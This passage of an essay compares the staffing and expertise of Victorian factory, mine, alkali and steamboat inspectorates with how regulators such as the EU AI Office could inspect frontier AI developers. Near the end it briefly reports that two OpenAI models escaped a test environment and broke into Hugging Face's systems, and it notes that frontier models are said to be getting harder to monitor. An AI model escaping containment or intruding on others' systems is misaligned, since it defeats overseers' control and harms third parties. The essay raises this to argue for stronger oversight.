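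A low conviction rate is just as ambiguous. Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions, but this was during the relay dispute of 1849, when the law was in doubt. Those cases are poor evidence of how magistrates treated a straightforward charge of employing an under-age child. A national average would combine such test cases with routine ones. It would also combine Lancashire with districts where few magistrates had any connection with cotton.

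Godfrey's own figures come from prosecutions in which mill owners were the accusers. The Worsted Committee, a body of woollen manufacturers, brought these cases and employed agents to catch workers who took home yarn, cloth or waste. The cases are a useful comparison because they went to the same kind of local court as the factory inspectors' cases.

| Prosecutions of workers and dealers | Conviction rate |
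| --- | --- |
| All Worsted Committee cases, 1844–76 | 82.4% |
| Factory employees | 76.9% |
| Pawnbrokers and dealers | 65.3% |
| Simple theft, Bradford, 1865–70 | 64.0% |

In Bradford and neighbouring East Morley, 80 per cent of the magistrates were mill owners, and they convicted workers accused of stealing from mills more readily than they convicted ordinary thieves. The strength of the evidence explains much of this pattern, though it may look like the bias Horner complained of, working in the other direction. Godfrey points out that the evidence against these workers was often very strong. Many had the material on them when they were caught, or hidden at home. Magistrates openly loathed the dealers' trade but convicted fewer dealers, who had ordinary reasons for keeping unmarked cloth and could produce an invoice.

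Like Horner, the Committee complained that magistrates obstructed its cases, and it kept printing summaries of the law and sending deputations to explain the Acts to them. If ignorance of the law sometimes led magistrates to dismiss the manufacturers' own prosecutions, it must sometimes have led them to dismiss the inspectors' cases too.

The difference in punishment is harder to dismiss. A worker convicted of taking materials typically faced a large fine or a month in prison, whereas the Ashworths had paid one pound for each offence. The two laws set different penalties, so the magistrates were not solely responsible. But the difference supports Carson's point that Victorian society regarded a worker's theft as real crime and an employer's breach of the Factory Act as something less serious.

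Historians can also reach different conclusions about the magistrates depending on which ones they count. Manufacturers made up less than 5 per cent of Lancashire's county magistrates in the middle of the century, and 12.5 per cent of those eligible to sit in Yorkshire's West Riding between 1840 and 1880. These figures make manufacturers look too few to matter because they don't show who sat in the small local courts in the textile towns, where factory cases were heard. The proportion there could be as high as Bradford's.

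### When does a fine deter?

Whatever the conviction rate, a fine discourages an owner only if he expects it to cost him more than he gains by breaking the law. Let *p* be the chance of punishment over some period, *F* the fine, and *G* the gain from the offence over the same period. For an owner who cares only about money, the fine deters if:

*p* × *F* > *G*

If inspectors can prosecute him several times in the period, *p* becomes the number of convictions he should expect.

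Hutchins and Harrison cite a rise from 2s 2d to 4s 8d in the weekly wage of children old enough to work the full day, which gives a rough figure for *G*. (A pound was twenty shillings, and a shilling twelve pence.) An owner who worked an eleven-year-old for the full day at the old wage, when he should have hired a thirteen-year-old at the new one, would have saved 2s 6d a week, or 125 shillings over a fifty-week year.

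The value of *F* comes from the Ashworth case of 1837, where each conviction came to 37 shillings with costs. The owner in this example would recover that in about fifteen weeks, so an inspector would have had to convict him more than three times a year for the same child to make the offence unprofitable.

No inspector could do that. Suppose, generously, that an inspector visited each mill twice a year, found the child on half of those visits, prosecuted half the offences he found, and won three-quarters of his cases. The owner could then expect 2 × ½ × ½ × ¾ = 0.375 convictions a year. The table shows what different fines would cost him on average.

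| Cost of each conviction | Expected cost per year | Gain per year | Does it deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 shillings (Ashworth case) | 14 shillings | 125 shillings | No |
| £5 | 37s 6d | 125 shillings | No |
| £20 (maximum fine in 1833) | 150 shillings | 125 shillings | Yes |

At this rate of detection, a conviction would have to cost the owner more than about £16 13s to be a deterrent. Parliament had allowed fines of up to £20, so magistrates could have deterred such an owner under the existing law. On these assumptions, Cawood's judgement that it was cheaper to pay the fines and go on employing the children is right by a wide margin. It would still be right if the estimate of *G* were halved, because the fine would still have to exceed £8.

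Larger fines would have achieved little in a district run like Stuart's. If the inspector prosecuted one in twenty of the offences he discovered, the owner could expect 0.0375 convictions a year. Even if every conviction brought the maximum fine, the owner would pay an average of only 15 shillings a year.

The estimate of *G* is the weakest part of the calculation. It may be too low for a mill that could not find enough older children and would have had to stop its machines for part of the day. It may be too high for the owner if the child had a convincing false certificate, because the family could then demand a thirteen-year-old's wage and keep most of the gain. In that case, fining the owner did not punish the person with the strongest motive. The twenty-shilling fine on parents was a weak deterrent too, since a father who gained 2s 6d a week could earn it back in eight weeks.

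An owner also gained from every under-age child in the mill but was penalized only for the offences the inspector could prove. An owner with thirty such children and three convictions was therefore in a much better position than the table suggests.

By this formula, almost every owner would have broken the law, yet Horner thought most of them broadly obeyed it. Some had reasons to comply that the formula leaves out. Cawood names John Greg, John Wood and Henry McConnell as owners who complied fully and ran model schools for their children. Others may have disliked appearing in court or in a published report, which made a conviction worse for them than the fine alone. The formula best describes the owners who, in Horner's view, cared only about money. For them, fines like those the Ashworths paid were a modest business expense.

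### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

The sceptical case goes back at least to the economist W. H. Hutt, who argued in *The Factory System of the Early Nineteenth Century* (1926, republished by Mises Daily) that reformers had exaggerated the evils of the early mills and that those evils would have disappeared without legislation. He also distrusted the inspectors as witnesses. A passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) suggests that their "vested interest" helped keep "the supposed horrors of unregulated industry" in the public eye.

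Historians depend heavily on the inspectors' reports, and inspectors had an interest in showing that their work was necessary. But Horner's 1839 report does not read like an attempt to make mill owners look bad. It found that most of them broadly obeyed the law. Horner blamed parents and spinners as much as the masters for the employment of under-age children, and he described one owner as a "most benevolent good man" even though he had found such a child in the man's mill.

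The economist Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) argues that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over smaller water-powered ones. Water mills relied more on children and had to run long hours when the river was high to make up for time lost when it was low. Limits on hours therefore hurt them most, and owners of steam mills could gain from a law that raised their competitors' costs.

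Some of the evidence fits Marvel's argument. Horner always maintained that the largest and most enlightened manufacturers needed no persuasion, and Martin finds that support for the Act spread from the late 1840s, especially among owners of large establishments. Owners who obeyed the law also had good reason to want inspectors to catch competitors who did not. But Parliament let water mills make up some of their lost time, which is odd if the purpose was to burden them. The manufacturers who pressed the government in 1836 to exempt twelve-year-olds evidently did not think the Act helped them. Marvel's argument is also mainly about who gained from the law. It depends on the Act having imposed real costs on somebody, which it could hardly have done if owners had been free to ignore it.

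Clark Nardinelli went further in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), arguing that child labour in textiles was already declining. New machinery reduced the demand for small children, and as family incomes rose, more parents could do without their children's wages. On this view the Acts sped up a decline that would have happened anyway. Similarly, Bartrip notes that the employment of women in mining was falling before Parliament banned it underground in 1842.

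The official returns of factory employment are the best, though imperfect, check on this argument. They show that the share of cotton-mill workers under thirteen fell from about 13 per cent in 1835 to about 5 per cent in 1838. In those three years the nine-hour limit came fully into force and Horner began his prosecutions in Lancashire. Machinery and family incomes do not usually change so much in three years, so the Act is the more likely cause of the fall.

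Some of that fall took place only on paper. Mill owners supplied the numbers, and a girl of eleven with a certificate giving her age as thirteen counted as thirteen. The returns also covered only the mills, so a child who left one for a lace works or a small workshop disappeared from the figures while still working.

The proportion then rose again, to about 14 per cent by 1874. This rise is hard to reconcile with the view that machinery and higher incomes were steadily removing children from the mills, or with the view that the Acts ended child labour. After 1844 the law let children start at eight and work about half a day, and employers adapted by hiring them in two sets. These children worked much shorter hours than those of 1833 and had to attend school, but the mills still employed a great many of them.

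Wages provide evidence that depends less on people's honesty about ages. The wage of children old enough to work a full day more than doubled. If owners had been able to ignore the Act, they would have had no reason to pay more for a child of thirteen than for one of eleven who could do the same work. The trade in false certificates also suggests that owners could not simply ignore the Act, since nobody would have bought one unless a child without one was harder to employ. The witnesses who gave Parliament the wage figures had reasons to exaggerate, and a trade boom could also have raised wages. Still, owners were paying extra for workers they could employ legally, even though the fines alone gave them little reason to.

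## What changed when inspectors were technical specialists?

The factory inspectors of 1833 needed little technical knowledge, because most of the offences they looked for concerned workers' ages and hours. Mines, chemical works and steamboats had dangers that a layman could miss, such as explosive gas or a boiler about to burst. Governments therefore began to hire inspectors who understood the technology, although for mines and steamboats they did so only on their second attempt at inspection.

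| Inspectorate | Expertise | Number | What they checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British coal mines, 1843 | None in mining | 1 | Whether owners employed women, girls or young boys underground |
| British coal mines, from 1850 | Mining engineering; from 1855, seven years in mine management | 4 at first, 12 by 1870 | Ventilation, gas, lamps, explosives and the causes of deaths |
| British alkali works, from 1863 | Chemistry | 1, with 4 sub-inspectors | The share of acid gas that each works condensed |
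| US steamboats, from 1838 | Knowledge of steamboats, but no stake in making them | One or more in each judge's district | Whether hull, engines and boilers seemed sound |
| US steamboats, from 1852 | Separate inspectors for hulls and for boilers | 9 supervisors, with local inspectors in each district | Boiler strength in a set test, boiler materials, safety valves, the competence of engineers and pilots |

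### Coal mines

The Coal Mines Act of 1842 banned women and girls from working underground and regulated the work of boys. It also provided for an inspector, and Hugh Seymour Tremenheere took up the post in 1843, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health. Tremenheere was a barrister who had inspected schools, and he had to cover about 2,000 coal mines alone. The Act set no safety standards, so he wrote mostly about how mining families lived. His ignorance of engineering hardly mattered in this job, since he could recognise a breach of the ban on women working underground without technical knowledge.

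In 1844 an explosion at Haswell colliery in County Durham killed 95 men and boys, and the government sent the scientists Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell to investigate. Further disasters led Parliament to set up a mine safety inspectorate in 1850. According to *Dancing in the halls of the rich* (Singleton and Reveley, 2023), the new inspectors earned much less than factory inspectors, and the Home Office privately thought them second-rate men in search of an easy life.

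Their expertise shows in what they wrote about particular mines. After 189 men died at Wood Pit near Wigan in 1878, Inspector Henry Hall criticised the managers for sending the air round the mine in one current over a very long distance. Air that picks up gas in one part of a mine carries it to the next, so the layout was dangerous. An untrained visitor would have felt a draught and thought the mine well ventilated.

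An inspector who knew the remedy could not always impose it. The Home Office told inspectors not to antagonise coal owners with prosecutions, which required its permission. Before an explosion killed 176 people at Llanerch in South Wales in 1890, Inspector Martin had been pressing the owners to replace naked lights with safety lamps. The owners promised to do so but delayed, and the miners sided with them, since some disliked the lamps' weaker light.

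Inspectors also had too little time. The inspector for South Staffordshire and Worcestershire and his assistant made 278 inspections in 1878, although a thorough examination of one large mine would have taken several days. The experts were also sometimes wrong. Everyone considered the mine at Micklefield in Yorkshire perfectly safe, and Inspector Wardell had never found a trace of gas there, but in 1896 an explosion killed 63 people. He concluded that coal dust had spread the explosion, a danger that engineers had only recently begun to take seriously.

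Deaths from underground accidents of all kinds fell from 2.75 per 1,000 coal miners in 1871 to 1.34 in 1900. The death rate from gas and dust explosions fell by nearly 90 per cent, from 0.66 per 1,000 in 1870 to 0.07 in 1900. Single years can mislead because one disaster can multiply the total. Major explosions killed 30 people in 1888 and 263 in 1890. These figures also start twenty years after inspection began, so they cannot show what happened when the engineers arrived.

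It is unclear how much of the fall the inspectors caused. The economic historians Murray and Silvestre, whom Singleton and Reveley cite, attribute most of it to small technical improvements such as better lamps and ventilation. Singleton and Reveley reply that regulation was partly designed to make owners adopt those improvements. Metal mines, which came under the same organisation in 1872, are a rough comparison. Their death rate moved between 1.60 and 2.92 per 1,000 up to 1900, without the downward trend seen in coal. But they had only two inspectors at first, and little of the gas that the new lamps and fans were meant to address. This fits the view that experts helped most where engineers had already found a remedy. Falls of roof and sides had no simple remedy, and still caused almost half of the deaths in coal mines between 1896 and 1907.

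### Did the mines inspectors side with the owners?

The seven-year rule meant that every new inspector had been a mine manager. Many miners distrusted the mines inspectors, for much the same reason that the Factory Office had distrusted recruits from the trade. After an explosion killed at least 207 people at Blantyre in Scotland in 1877, the MP Alexander Macdonald, a former miner, accused inspectors of "dancing in the halls of the rich". He also alleged that miners who wrote to an inspector about dangerous conditions lost their jobs because their names reached the manager. J. M. Foster, a working miner, wrote in 1885 that he had never seen an inspector in nearly twenty years, above or below ground.

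The inspectors mixed with the coal owners. They drew up each district's special safety rules with committees of owners, and after one heated negotiation in the 1860s the inspector received a gold snuff box. They also belonged to the same professional institutes as owners and managers, and these institutes did not admit workmen or union officials.

Singleton and Reveley tested the charge of bias by reading what inspectors wrote about every fatal explosion in the even-numbered years from 1870 to 1900. They each recorded separately whom the inspector had blamed, then resolved their disagreements. The table shows how often inspectors held management wholly or partly responsible.

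| Type of explosion | Share of all cases | Share of cases where the inspector clearly blamed someone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas or coal dust | 33% | 51% |
| Gas or coal dust, at least 10 deaths | 68% | 84% |
| Blasting | 4% | 7% |

Inspectors blamed management for most of the worst disasters, so they were unlikely to be simply serving the owners. Blasting accidents are harder to interpret because they usually killed one man who was handling explosives, and his own mistake was often a reasonable explanation. But Singleton and Reveley point out that inspectors tended to overlook exhaustion and bad materials, such as black powder that a spark from a hand tool could set off. They conclude that the inspectors were biased in these smaller cases.

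Publicity may explain part of the difference. A disaster that killed a hundred people brought reporters, an inquest and questions in Parliament, while a single blasting death attracted little notice. Inspectors may also have been easier on management in private. When an inspector named Johnstone informally surveyed west Midlands colleagues in 1910, they attributed less than 2 per cent of accidents to neglect or rule-breaking by mine officials, about 44 per cent to the workmen, and most of the rest to unpreventable causes.

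The study acknowledges that it also cannot show whether inspectors were lenient before an accident, which matters more for safety. Foster's remedy was to recruit sub-inspectors from among the miners, who knew the work but had never managed a mine. The government resisted this. From 1872 miners could inspect their own mines, but their inspections had no official standing.

### Acid from alkali works

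Alkali works made soda for soap, glass and textiles by the Leblanc process, which begins by treating salt with sulphuric acid. This gives off hydrogen chloride, a gas that turns into hydrochloric acid in damp air and kills trees and crops. In 1836 William Gossage, a Worcestershire manufacturer, invented a tower in which trickling water absorbed almost all of the gas. Parliament relied on this invention in the Alkali Act of 1863, which required every works to condense at least 95 per cent of the gas.

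The Board of Trade appointed Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who had studied the air of Manchester, as the first inspector. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, the Board left him free to decide how to monitor the works and secured four sub-inspectors for him after a struggle with the Treasury. He needed the freedom because the Act set a numerical standard that nobody had a routine way to check. An inspector had to know how much gas the process had produced and how much was leaving the chimney, and he could not judge either by eye.

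The percentage limit also let a works release more gas as it produced more. A works that produced 100 tons of gas a week could legally release five tons, and one that produced 200 could release ten. In 1874 Parliament added a limit on the amount of acid in a given volume of chimney gas, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. An inspector could check this by sampling the chimney gas, without estimating the works' output.

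Historians usually regard Smith's inspectorate as a success. That success is hard to quantify because regular measurement began only with the inspectorate, and the figures for earlier years are estimates. Manufacturers also had a growing incentive of their own to capture the acid, because they could use it to make bleaching powder.

*The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862–1890* (Hawes, 1995) reports that inspectors in this Lancashire town, a centre of the industry, eventually limited the escape of hydrogen chloride but had great difficulty with other fumes, particularly hydrogen sulphide from heaps of process waste. Smith and his staff were equally qualified to deal with both gases. However, they had a proven device and a numerical limit for hydrogen chloride from the start, and for most of this period they had nothing comparable for the waste heaps.

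### Boilers on American steamboats

The American steamboat law of 1838 already required expert inspectors. Federal district judges had to appoint people who knew about steamboats and had no interest in making engines or boilers. The inspectors were to examine a boat "when called upon". *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that looks for lessons for AI regulation, explains why the law failed. People who understood steamboats usually had money in building them, so judges had few candidates and appointed some men with doubtful credentials. The law also didn't define a safe boiler, so each inspector decided for himself. The *Henry Clay* apparently had a valid licence when it was lost on the Hudson in July 1852, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats.

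Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later. It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers and set maximum pressures. It also required a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits during the test, but does not explode as it would if full of steam. Engineers and pilots had to prove their competence to be licensed. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, and each district had inspectors of hulls and of boilers, as Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes.

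Both laws, then, called for inspectors with technical knowledge. The second also gave them a definite test to apply and supervisors to answer to.

Steamboat deaths appeared to fall sharply after the new law took effect. In the eight months before it, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. In 1853, Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported that no passengers had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the seven months since the law took effect, compared with more than 500 in the same months of 1852. Its writer had campaigned for the law and was openly proud of it. The comparison also overstates the law's effect because 1852 was an exceptionally bad year, and such a year is usually followed by a better one, with or without a new law.

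Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, made a better comparison by assembling data on explosions, deaths and traffic over a longer period. They found that the 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law, sharply reduced explosions at first. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per mile travelled from the beginning. They suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for boiler research and publishing the results than by regulating boilers.

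The new service had its own failures. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that officials in the magazine's district were not enforcing the new requirements on owners. The Treasury Department, which was responsible for the service, introduced a patented device, the Evans safety guard, to prevent explosions. Working engineers turned against it, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure of scientific technology. An expert's device can fail if the people who use it every day do not accept it.

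The worst disaster came in April 1865, thirteen years after the law, when the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Probably more than 1,700 died. The boat's boiler had been poorly and illegally repaired, and it was carrying far more people than it was designed for. Anyone on the landing could have seen the crowding, though it took skill to find the boiler's weakness. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, set uniform qualifications for its inspectors, and gave them the power to limit the number of passengers.

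### Doctors and engineers in the factory inspectorate

By the 1890s the factory inspectors also faced dangers they were not trained to recognise. From 1895 doctors had to report anthrax and lead, phosphorus and arsenic poisoning contracted in factories. An ordinary inspector could see dust in a lead works, but could not tell whether lead was causing a worker's stomach pains. Thomas Legge, a doctor, became the first Medical Inspector of Factories in 1898, and an electrical inspector followed in 1902.

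These specialists joined the generalists and did not replace them. They were also salaried officials, unlike the engineers who would have arbitrated over fencing.

### Massachusetts and Ontario

American states and Canadian provinces borrowed much of their factory law from Britain, but not the way Britain staffed its inspectorate. Herron attended the inspectors' annual convention in Detroit in 1905, and *Factory Inspection in the United States* reports that practically all of them owed their jobs to party work. One young cigar-maker had helped to elect the governor, and a woman from the same office was a former governor's sister-in-law. Because of low pay and changes of government, newcomers outnumbered returning inspectors every year. Ohio, which required its chief inspector to be an expert mechanic, had a more stable staff than most, with four chiefs in twenty years.

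Massachusetts took more care than most states over whether its inspectors were personally fit for the job. Many people considered its safety laws the best in the country, and it had the police enforce them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Critique of State Action* reports that a state commission found in 1910 that fifteen police inspectors covered the state, one of whom needed two years to get round his district. Critics thought the hiring standard was too low and objected to the preference given to elderly Civil War veterans. Many of the state board of health's inspectors were physicians, but they could order changes in a factory only through the police inspectors, and the two groups were under orders not to communicate.

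Ontario appointed three inspectors in 1887: Robert Barber, a manufacturer; James Brown, a mechanic and union activist; and O. A. Rocque, a former Ottawa alderman. Tucker's *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism* (1988) follows their work up to 1900. A factory superintendent testified that Rocque had gone through twelve rooms in under half an hour, spoken to none of the workers and declared himself satisfied.

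The three inspectors and a fourth, Margaret Carlyle, who joined in 1895 to deal with women's and children's work, prosecuted 35 charges in thirteen years. Only two concerned general health and safety. Over the same period employers reported 207 deaths and 2,632 serious injuries, and the inspectors prosecuted no employer for a safety offence over any of them.

Ontario was short of inspectors. In 1901 it had 6,543 manufacturing establishments with five or more workers, or about 1,640 for each inspector. But short staffing cannot fully explain why the other inspectors laid so few charges, because Brown brought 31 of the 35 with the same pay and powers. The courts acquitted outright in only three cases, so they were not the obstacle either. Tucker puts more weight on what the inspectors believed, including that most accidents were the workers' own fault. Barber welcomed a court ruling that owners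 had to guard the parts that drove a saw but not the blade, although his own government had argued for a broader reading of the law. He and Brown both knew factories first-hand, but Barber as an owner and Brown as a worker.

Weak inspectorates may still have done some good. The Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* reports that the share of Connecticut factories found breaking the law fell from an average of 50 per cent in 1887–95 to 18 per cent in 1897–1905. That probably overstates the inspectors' effect, because manufacturers had begun selling machines with guards already fitted. Poorly trained inspectors also find fewer violations, which makes factories look more compliant than they are.

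### Which tasks needed an expert?

George Price, a physician who investigated American factories, complained in 1919 that the states had modelled safety inspection on the enforcement of child-labour laws. He argued that checking for dangers to health and safety took special knowledge that checking for children did not. One employer told him that the typical inspector could not tell "a belt shifter from a steam pipe".

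The records of these inspectorates mostly support Price's distinction. An honest official who was willing to act, and who had a right of entry and a clear rule, could check working hours under the fixed day, count a steamboat's passengers and lifeboats, or see whether miners were using naked lights. In Ontario, 33 of the 35 charges concerned matters of this kind, such as the employment of children and the hours of women.

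Writing the rules and designing the tests required experts. An engineer had to decide how much pressure a boiler should withstand, and a chemist had to work out how to measure the gas in a chimney. A competent technician could then carry out most of the checks. Because the experts had made the difficult judgements in advance instead of leaving them to each visit, the result depended less on who carried out the inspection.

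Some dangers could not be reduced to a standard test. The right ventilation for one mine might be wrong for another, so the inspector had to understand the particular mine. Diagnosing an industrial disease and finding the cause of an explosion also needed an expert each time. Legislators had to cover such dangers with general words such as "safe" or "as far as practicable", whose effect depended on the inspector's judgment. Ontario left the interpretation of such words to a former alderman. In American states with laws of this kind, many employers did nothing until an inspector came and told them what "suitable" meant.

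Exact rules also caused trouble because technology changed. New York's law of 1886 required automatic hatches over lift shafts, but these worked badly at the speed of most lifts. The inspectors knew this but had to enforce the rule anyway. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar weakness. It would have covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have stopped covering powerful models as they became cheaper to train. The state could have changed the number of operations but not the cost threshold. Parliament took eleven years to pass the new Act needed to improve the alkali limit.

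AI inspection includes both clerical and specialist work. A clerk can check whether a developer reported an incident within the 72 hours New York allows, but judging whether the developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability needs someone who could have designed them.

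## Who should inspect frontier AI developers, and how can they be hired?

About half of the AI Office's staff work in the two units that enforce the rules on developers. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the Office had 145 people in six teams in July 2026. The regulation and compliance unit had 34, and the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38.

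Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put what must be the same unit at 36 two days earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament earlier in the year that it had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* figure of about 40. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for the two units together, one fewer than Soares. Rounding and ordinary turnover would explain gaps of this size. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group calling for firm enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, probably counting one unit.

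The European Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in its AI Office in 2027, but may postpone or stop recruitment if the budget falls short (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). In autumn 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but it still had only 145 in July 2026.

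Critics want a much larger staff. The non-profit Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph reports. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200. Virkkunen had promised the same number for the team that enforces the EU's rules on online platforms, according to the European Business Review.

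### Six officials per developer

In 1833 each factory official had about 250 mills to look after. If the AI safety unit divided its 38 people equally among six leading developers, each developer would have about six officials. The unit also has other companies to deal with, since 27 had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025. Divided equally among all 27, its staff would still provide more than one official for each.

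The AI Office can therefore visit the firms easily enough, but it lacks people with the expertise to understand what the firms show them and the time to keep up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Cotton mills changed much more slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of one was still accurate months later.

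The questions are also harder. According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic included some about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An official who had never monitored a model could not judge the quality of the answers, only whether they arrived on time.

### Pay and hiring rules

Recent AI Office vacancies offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading developers can easily earn seven figures, more than eight times the top of the Office's range, and a few have packages worth hundreds of millions.

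Britain has more freedom to pay well. Its AI Security Institute offers more than typical civil service salaries. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre's budget of $10 million a year would pay for ten people at $1 million each.

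The British institute's success is only a partial guide to hiring inspectors, because its staff do research and have no law to enforce. Many scientists probably prefer running experiments to preparing a case against a company. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave it an inspector's powers, some of the people who joined for the research might leave.

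The AI Office has other hiring difficulties besides pay. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. By July 2026 the Office had a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. Applicants for the new posts must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass a general computer-based, multiple-choice recruitment test. The Office also faces informal pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. The British institute, by contrast, advertises that it can take people of nearly all nationalities for many of its technical roles.

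The citizenship rule is defensible because inspectors will see secrets that foreign governments would like to have. But it excludes most of the world's AI specialists, and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few are European. The general test is harder to defend. It resembles the factory inspectors' examination of 1881, which kept out people who knew how factories worked until Sir William Harcourt made an exception. A similar exception would let the AI Office appoint proven specialists without making them wait for a test slot.

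### Permanent public specialists

A government can staff an inspectorate in the traditional way, with career officials who are experts. At best, these inspectors have legal powers, owe nothing to the developers, and build up knowledge in one place. Robert Angus Smith's alkali inspectorate worked like this. Alexander Redgrave had 34 years to learn the work as he rose from clerk to chief inspector of factories.

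The AI Office's new posts do not offer such a career. They are one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years at most. A specialist who starts in 2027 will have to leave by 2033, after learning how each developer works. The developers are the employers most likely to pay well for that experience, so an official in the fifth year has a reason not to annoy them.

By 1850, the factory inspectors had won pensions and a higher grade for good sub-inspectors, which gave their staff a reason to stay. An AI inspectorate could offer both. It would also need a senior technical grade that pays as much as management, or its best evaluators would have to stop evaluating models to earn more. It would need more than one or two senior posts as well, because Redgrave and Robert Baker fought over seniority when neither could rise any higher.

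Outside experts can help, but they cannot replace permanent staff. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel gives the Office access to expertise it could not afford to employ. Michael Faraday provided similar help after the Haswell colliery explosion, but the other mines still needed inspectors.

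Low pay is the main weakness of this model, as it was with the early mines inspectors. A government that pays an eighth of the market rate will get some excellent people who believe in the work, and others who could not get a better-paid job. It may struggle to tell them apart, because judging the candidates also takes expertise.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose instead that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, do most of the checking and see developers' non-public information. A private firm can set its own pay and hire whom it likes. If it lacks an expert in, say, biological weapons, it can subcontract to a firm that has one or form a consortium with it. Private auditing could grow faster than any government department. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain business from it,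 though the proposal also includes strict controls on auditors.

Developers usually pay the private auditors who inspect them, which can compromise the auditors' independence. Having few developers to inspect helps a public inspectorate, but it makes a private auditor more dependent on each client. An accounting firm with 300 equal-sized clients loses a third of one per cent of its income if one leaves, while an auditor whose only clients are three equal-sized frontier developers would lose a third. Several of the auditor's own staff could therefore lose their jobs if a report angered one developer.

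Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Robert Rickards dealt with the same problem with surgeons by choosing them himself. A public body could likewise assign an auditor to each developer and change the assignment every few years.

Brundage and colleagues also say that alternatives to payment by the company need urgent exploration. There are at least three:

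- **A levy:** Each developer pays a fixed charge to a public body, which pays the auditor. The money still comes from the developer, but the developer cannot withhold it from an auditor it dislikes.
- **Insurers:** An insurer wants to know the true risk because it will have to pay for accidents. But it has little reason to care about harms its policy excludes, or about a catastrophe so large that it could never pay the claims.
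- **Taxpayers:** This breaks the financial link completely, but a government that wants to please the industry can cut the budget.

The levy seems the best of these. It is also familiar, since regulators in finance commonly charge fees to the firms they oversee.

Somebody must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a factory inspector could cancel a certifying surgeon's appointment from 1844. It should also repeat some of the audits. Leonard Horner discovered the false certificate near Bury by looking at the girl it described, and checking that the surgeon had filled in the form correctly would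 not have exposed it. But repeating an audit takes people qualified to do the original, so the body would still have to compete for specialists, though it would need fewer of them.

Hospitality is less of a problem with auditors, because a free dinner matters little compared with a contract worth millions. Career prospects are a bigger problem, since a young auditor may hope to work for the client one day, and the client may hope to hire them.

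### A dedicated team for each developer

American bank supervision offers a third model, in which officials watch a firm continuously and decide for themselves what to examine. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Team members read the firm's daily, weekly and monthly reports. They also meet regularly with its staff, from the board down, and ask them how they became comfortable with particular decisions. Occasionally they investigate one subject in depth. Supervisors can work from outside the firm's offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do.

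A team like this gets to know one company's systems, habits and people. It also works between product releases, when much of the danger may arise. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inspector who checked only finished products would have had no reason to be there. A team that already knew how OpenAI ran its tests might have asked how secure the environment was. Uuk notes, however, that the AI Act generally exempts testing before release.

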